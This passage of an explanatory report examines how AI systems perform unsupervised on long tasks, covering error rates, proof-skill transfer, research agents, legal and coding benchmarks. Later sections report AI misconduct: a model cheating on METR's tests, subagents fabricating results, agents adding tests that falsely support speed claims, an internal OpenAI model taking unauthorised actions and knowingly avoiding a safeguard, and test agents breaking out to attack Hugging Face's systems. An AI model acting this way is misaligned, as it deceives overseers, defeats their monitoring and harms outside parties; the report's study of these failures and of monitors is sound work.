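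Errors in real tasks may not be independent either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls independence a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law, and suggests that runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong. The example shows a similar pattern if the average error rate stays at 10% but a step goes wrong 5% of the time after a correct step and 55% of the time after a wrong one. The chance of an error-free run rises from 12% to 34%, but runs with errors now contain three on average instead of 2.3.

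Wang and colleagues use a different model, in which runs can recover from errors. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, only about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show that noticing and undoing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them.

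### The cost of an error that nobody catches

Suppose an initially undetected error wastes 100 days of work if people keep relying on the result, but only five days if they find the error and withdraw the result in time. For a proof, if readers find 90% of such errors in time, the expected loss from each is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 days. If the error is an irreversible action, finding it later doesn't reduce the damage, so the expected loss is the full 100 days.

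OpenAI limited the damage from the sign error in its October release by withdrawing the affected papers the next day. But withdrawal only helps if someone finds the error. If readers found 20% of errors in time, the expected loss from an undetected error in a proof would be 81 days, not far below the expected loss from an irreversible action.

These losses can decide whether a system is worth leaving unsupervised. In the 20-step task with the 80% checker, an average of 0.4 errors go undetected per run. If the losses from each error are added together, the expected loss per run is 5.8 days when people can withdraw the results and 40 days when every step is irreversible. If a run saves 20 days of work, the system is well worth using in the first case and harmful in the second. The checker would have to catch more than 90% of errors to make the irreversible version worth running.

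Most real tasks have only a few irreversible steps. If one of the 20 steps is irreversible, the expected loss is about 7.5 days, two of which come from that step. If a person can reliably check it in an hour, they should, even if the system does everything else alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends the same approach, with more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair. It also warns that undoing a command may not undo its consequences. For example, restoring a file on one computer doesn't recall a version that customers have already downloaded.

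### The case that the skill will transfer

OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck argues that long proofs require the same skills as other difficult work. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he says one mistake can invalidate a proof, so a system that handles long proofs must spot and fix its own errors. He adds that OpenAI's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow.

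Pachocki sees a "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research, and notes that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. He also expects large improvements in medicine, law and finance, although success is harder to measure there. He argues that long mathematical problems present much the same difficulty, because a year-long project may have a precise goal without anyone knowing exactly what to do on the first day. A system that learns to judge partial progress on such a project may therefore be able to judge it in law or medicine too.

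That is a serious argument, though both men work for a company that would benefit if it were true. Its weak point is the claim about self-correction, because a system can also produce a long correct proof by making many attempts and letting a checker choose among them. In June, most of the failed First Proof answers came without a warning, so a system can produce some correct proofs without reliably detecting when a proof has failed.

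OpenAI's unit-distance result is similarly limited as evidence. The company says the proof came from a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. This suggests that general training can produce mathematical skill, but not that mathematical skill improves work in biology. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* attributes the success partly to the model's broad knowledge and partly to its persistence with an approach people thought unlikely to work. Even with the largest budget, the model solved the problem only about half the time, and mathematicians had to verify the proof.

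### The case that it will transfer poorly

The opposing view is that AI is good at proofs because companies can train it on tasks with checkable answers. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that how easily AI can learn a task is proportional to how easily people can verify the result. Reinforcement learning needs a good checker to reward correct results reliably.

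In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, host Dwarkesh Patel says a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can repeat it thousands of times from the same starting point. He thinks this explains why AI has been slow to learn to use computers as people do. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, but shops block software that tries to place a thousand orders at once. Repeating a task under identical conditions also makes it easier to tell which decision caused a success. Patel calls this a naive theory from someone outside the AI companies, but it does explain why progress can be slow even when results are easy to check.

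Experiments with smaller models partly support both sides. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that gains in mathematics carried over to other tasks more consistently after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on worked examples. But the study tested more than 20 models, and most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains. MBZUAI's *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* reports that training a model only on hard mathematics problems made it worse at easier tasks in other fields.

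*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) suggests how both views could be partly right. Models trained on artificial reasoning tasks carried a preference for structured reasoning over to mathematics, but they still needed mathematical training to execute the details well. If proof training works the same way, a system might plan a legal case sensibly and still get the local filing rules wrong. But these experiments used far smaller models than the leading proof systems, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of transfer as still actively debated.

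### What would count against each view

If the skills behind long proofs are general, a model that gets better at proofs should also get better at work it has had little or no training for. It should detect its own mistakes in that work even when no test or error message reveals them. This view would be less plausible if successive models steadily improved at proofs while their medical or legal judgement stayed the same, or if self-correction disappeared whenever researchers removed the outside checker.

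If skill at proving theorems comes mainly from training on checkable tasks, progress should be fastest where companies can easily check answers and repeat the task. For example, models should quickly get better at using websites once companies build realistic copies of those sites for training. Large gains in a field with neither good checks nor repeatable tasks would count against this view, unless the company had trained the model on that field in some other way.

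A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than those that are hard to check for other reasons. A chemistry result that takes a month to reproduce is expensive to check, but people agree on what would confirm it. They may never agree on whether a lawyer chose the best strategy. Success in chemistry would therefore be weaker evidence that proof results carry over widely than success in legal strategy would.

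OpenAI's results of 26 October include computer science and physics, but those on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory are still mathematical proofs. They show how far proof can go in those subjects, not whether a system can do other work in them, such as running an experiment or maintaining a server.

A controlled comparison would be much more informative than comparing different companies' products, which differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of proof training. A company could train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computing, giving only one extra training on proofs. Experts in medicine, law and science would then grade both copies' work without knowing which was which. The tasks would have to be new to both copies, and neither could have a checker for its answers. If the proof-trained copy did clearly better, the extra proof training would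 be the likely cause.

One small test comes from 2023, when Patel asked Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that the medal would be just another benchmark, and Patel now says he was right. In June 2026, Sanderson said he thought a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that connected two known fields would be little evidence about office work, but one that required a whole new theory would show a level of intelligence likely to affect the rest of the economy. The proof came five months later, and mathematicians are still working out which kind it is.

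## How AI systems perform unsupervised outside mathematics

In 2026, several research teams let AI systems work unsupervised on research, legal questions, office projects and software. Their studies show how reliably the systems finish such work, and whether they fail in the ways that First Proof's referees found or in new ones. None of the studies isolated the effect of proof training, so they can't show how much skill at proving theorems carries over to other work.

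### Machine-learning research

The closest equivalent to First Proof outside mathematics is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an AI agent the central question from each of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The papers' lead authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to design a warning system for models that make predictions from tables of data. A model given records from one hospital may be less accurate on patients from another. The warning system had to sound an alarm only when accuracy fell, and it had to use features that only this type of model has.

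Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with a $3,000 budget for model calls and access to graphics processors and the open web. It handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People supplied no research ideas, but they intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite.

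The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the personality question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. On the warning system, it rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then argued in a paper that signals from inside the model give no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

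This failure closely resembles skipping a hard step in a proof. Testing a few signals can't show that no signal works, just as a few examples can't prove a general theorem. The agent also changed the task, because it was asked for a detector and wrote a paper arguing against one. A convincing negative result would have been useful, but it needed much stronger evidence. The instructions may have contributed, since the agent had to produce a paper and could not abstain.

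Other AI models that reviewed the papers found many of the same faults as the human graders, but this didn't fix the papers. The agents' own review component never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A proof harness can often answer an objection by rewriting one step, but these objections were to the choice of data and experiments, so the agents needed to start again. These runs also don't show that the AI reviewer had good judgement, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

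The agents rarely claimed to have finished when they had not, which was a common fault in the June proofs. They reported negative results openly and told the team that their own reviewer still rejected the drafts. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. Earlier systems did much worse on a different test. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites a finding from the 2025 benchmark MLR-Bench that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of tasks.

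Two failures in two attempts are compatible with any true success rate up to 84%, so the detailed reviews are more informative than the count. The graders were co-authors of the study and knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

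The team repeated the warning-system experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a real dataset, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its full $3,000 in just over two days, whereas both Claude runs had left more than half unspent. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results could be out of date.

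Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents kept getting their code to run for days, a task that gives immediate feedback, as Lean does. They failed at deciding whether an experiment was worth running, which gives no such feedback.

### How often people step in at OpenAI

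Figures from everyday work at OpenAI show a similar pattern. *Research acceleration* (2026) analyses the coding tasks that the company's own researchers gave to agents between January and July. Success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose over the period. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

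A success rate that includes human help can be far from the unsupervised success rate. Suppose agents succeeded on 70 of 100 tasks, and people intervened in 40 of those 70. The agents succeeded alone on 30. They might have succeeded on some of the other 40 without help, so if no intervention caused a failure, the unsupervised success rate is between 30% and 70%.

OpenAI doesn't explain what the interventions were. Telling an agent to continue helps little, but pointing out the cause of a bug can help as much as a hint in a proof. The figures therefore don't show whether the agents were skipping hard steps, misreading the task or just waiting for permission.

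OpenAI's sample excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may be the hardest to check. Researchers chose what to delegate and probably avoided tasks they expected an agent to fail. OpenAI also has an interest in the results, although this figure is not flattering. It announced at the same time that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The interventions don't contradict that claim, because OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works under human direction.

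### Theoretical science

The most encouraging evidence comes from theoretical work close to mathematics. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and the agents checked their claims with proofs or computations where possible.

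Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in optimisation, thermodynamics and three other areas. They also proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth area, but nobody has carried them out. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked by September. They estimate a full review would take them months, and they don't claim that everything is correct or new.

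This result is hard to compare with the two rejected machine-learning papers, because the swarms could choose their own questions within a field and drop those that went badly, while Opus 4.8 had to answer a question somebody else had set. *Into the Unknown* notes that when agents choose their own questions, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. Its test therefore gives agents a direction from an existing paper's author.

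The unreviewed output creates the same difficulty as OpenAI's October release of mathematics. If reviewers check a tenth of the results and find no serious error, they still know little about the rest unless they picked the sample at random. Checking already appears to take scientists substantial time. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

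Gusev and Bernal Neira also argue that a failure is evidence about only one model on one date, whereas later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment of Kirgis and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the next model will pass.

### Legal work and office projects

AI systems' scores on legal tests depend heavily on the scoring rule. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of legal services, distinguishes tests that give partial credit from those that require an answer to meet every criterion. By the stricter standard, the pass rate on Legal Research Bench rose from 48% in July to 55% in October. On LegalReasonBench, no model met every criterion on any matter. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests use different tasks and rules.

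Suppose a legal memo has 20 criteria, and a system meets each one 95% of the time. With partial credit, it scores 95% on average, but if its errors are independent, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. A client who relies on the memo without checking it needs the 36% figure if every criterion is essential. That figure is too pessimistic if some criteria concern style.

Proof grading is closer to the strict rule than to partial credit. ChatGPT's answer to Guth's problem was logically valid except that it relied on a theorem ChatGPT had made up, so partial credit could have given a worthless proof a high score. A legal memo that analyses every issue except the decisive one would have the same fault. The published pass rates don't show how many of the failed legal answers had this fault.

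Office work is also difficult because one document often depends on another. *DeliverBench* (2026) tests agents on professional projects that its developers reconstructed with experts. The agent has to reuse its earlier documents in later stages, so a wrong figure in the first spreadsheet can end up in the final report, much as a false lemma can undermine the rest of a proof.

To check the automatic grading, experts judged GPT-5.6 Sol's final documents for three of the projects. The experts and the grader agreed on 446 of 478 criteria, or 93%. The graders in the Ramanujan Challenge agreed with a mathematician much less often, but they had to give a three-way verdict on an entire proof, which is harder than answering yes or no about one criterion.

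Some of the 93% agreement could also be due to chance, since two graders who each passed 90% of criteria at random would agree 82% of the time. There were 32 disagreements, or about 11 per project, and a single disagreement could change the verdict on a project that had to meet every criterion. The automatic grader is probably good enough to compare agents across many projects, but an expert would still have to check the work on an individual client's project.

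### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can test software automatically, but they also have to maintain it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this difference in March. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test that uses automated checks to grade fixes for real software problems. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change.

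Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they would have accepted only 68% of these. METR adjusted the AI results for this inconsistency and still found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The tests had wrongly accepted these, much as the Nemotron checkers passed wrong proofs. Other changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers were stricter than First Proof's referees, who passed correct proofs despite similar faults of presentation.

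The comparison with human programmers is unfair in one respect, because people normally revise a change after a maintainer comments on it, whereas the AI systems had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later systems may do better. But the result shows that a test score can greatly overstate how much work is ready to use without review.

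Acceptance by a maintainer doesn't guarantee that a change works either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that AI agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 changes that projects had accepted, 18 produced the expected gain under the study's main measurement, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse.

In 17 of 28 cases, the new tests that came with these changes also passed on the old code, so they gave no evidence of an improvement. For example, an agent might claim to have cut a search from ten seconds to one, and add a test that the search returns the right names. That test would pass before and after the change, so it would show that the search still works but not that it is faster. This is the clearest counterpart to a false claim of completion in a proof, because the agent describes the work as done and offers evidence that looks relevant but doesn't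 support the claim.

Rejection rates can overstate how often agents fail. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 proposed changes, separates failures by the agent from rejections that were unexplained or resulted from the project's workflow. For instance, a project may reject a good change because another programmer has already fixed the issue. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected changes reflected a clear failure by the agent. It also cites a study in which 61.4% of agents' changes had no record of human review, which makes inadequate tests more worrying.

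Newer benchmarks are designed to grade code as a maintainer would. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses 100 tasks that experienced engineers wrote for software they know well. It gives partial credit for what works, caps the score if something essential is missing, and gives zero to a change that nobody should accept. The seven models tested had scores up to 35 points apart, and no task was solved by all seven. The top two were statistically tied but had complementary strengths, so a user might gain by running both, as ProofCouncil does with models from different companies. The benchmark's developers haven't yet had an independent judge audit its grading.

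### When a system cheats on the test

Automated grading also lets a system score well without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes on half its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

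METR detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depends greatly on how METR counts the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
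| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

A smaller example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those runs are left out and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is below eight hours under the first rule and above it under the other two.

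Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for the estimate. Counting cheating as success measures only how often the model can get a passing grade. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is the best guide for someone who needs the task done, but it may underestimate what the model could do without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

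OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report because it drew on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

Cheating resembles proving a different theorem in that the system does something other than the task and presents it as a solution. But cheating also involves using a forbidden method, whereas Moonshot broke no rule when it proved the wrong theorem in June.

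### Acting outside the permitted scope

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described problems with the internal general-purpose model that had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The model could work alone for very long periods. While OpenAI's staff were using it for other tasks, it acted against instructions and took actions it had no permission to take. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

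OpenAI says that it then made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests, so that it could look for similar behaviour before giving a model to more people.
- It trained the model further to reduce unauthorised actions. Its models had been worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training on this helped.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.
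- It made long runs easier for users to inspect and control.

The monitor has to follow the whole run because each action can look acceptable on its own. Similarly, a proof can answer the wrong question even if every line is correct.

To test the changes, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model doesn't always behave the same way in a rerun, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since then.

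In a more serious incident that month, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got onto the internet and attacked the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, of which about 700 took part. In response, OpenAI restricted its training environments and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

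Unlike these incidents, First Proof's failed answers were only wrong documents. A correct final answer would not excuse an attack on another company's computers.

Some lapses in the machine-learning experiment were milder forms of the same problem. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then ignored them later in the run. Forgetting a page limit is annoying but harmless, and better memory may fix it. Memory alone won't fix every case at OpenAI, though, because in at least one the model's own comments showed that it knew it was avoiding a safeguard.

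Experts can judge the unit-distance proof without knowing how the model behaves when it meets a restriction. Testing that behavior requires giving the system tools, clear limits on their use, and a task that would be easier if it broke those limits. Graders would then need to read the record of its actions as well as its answer.
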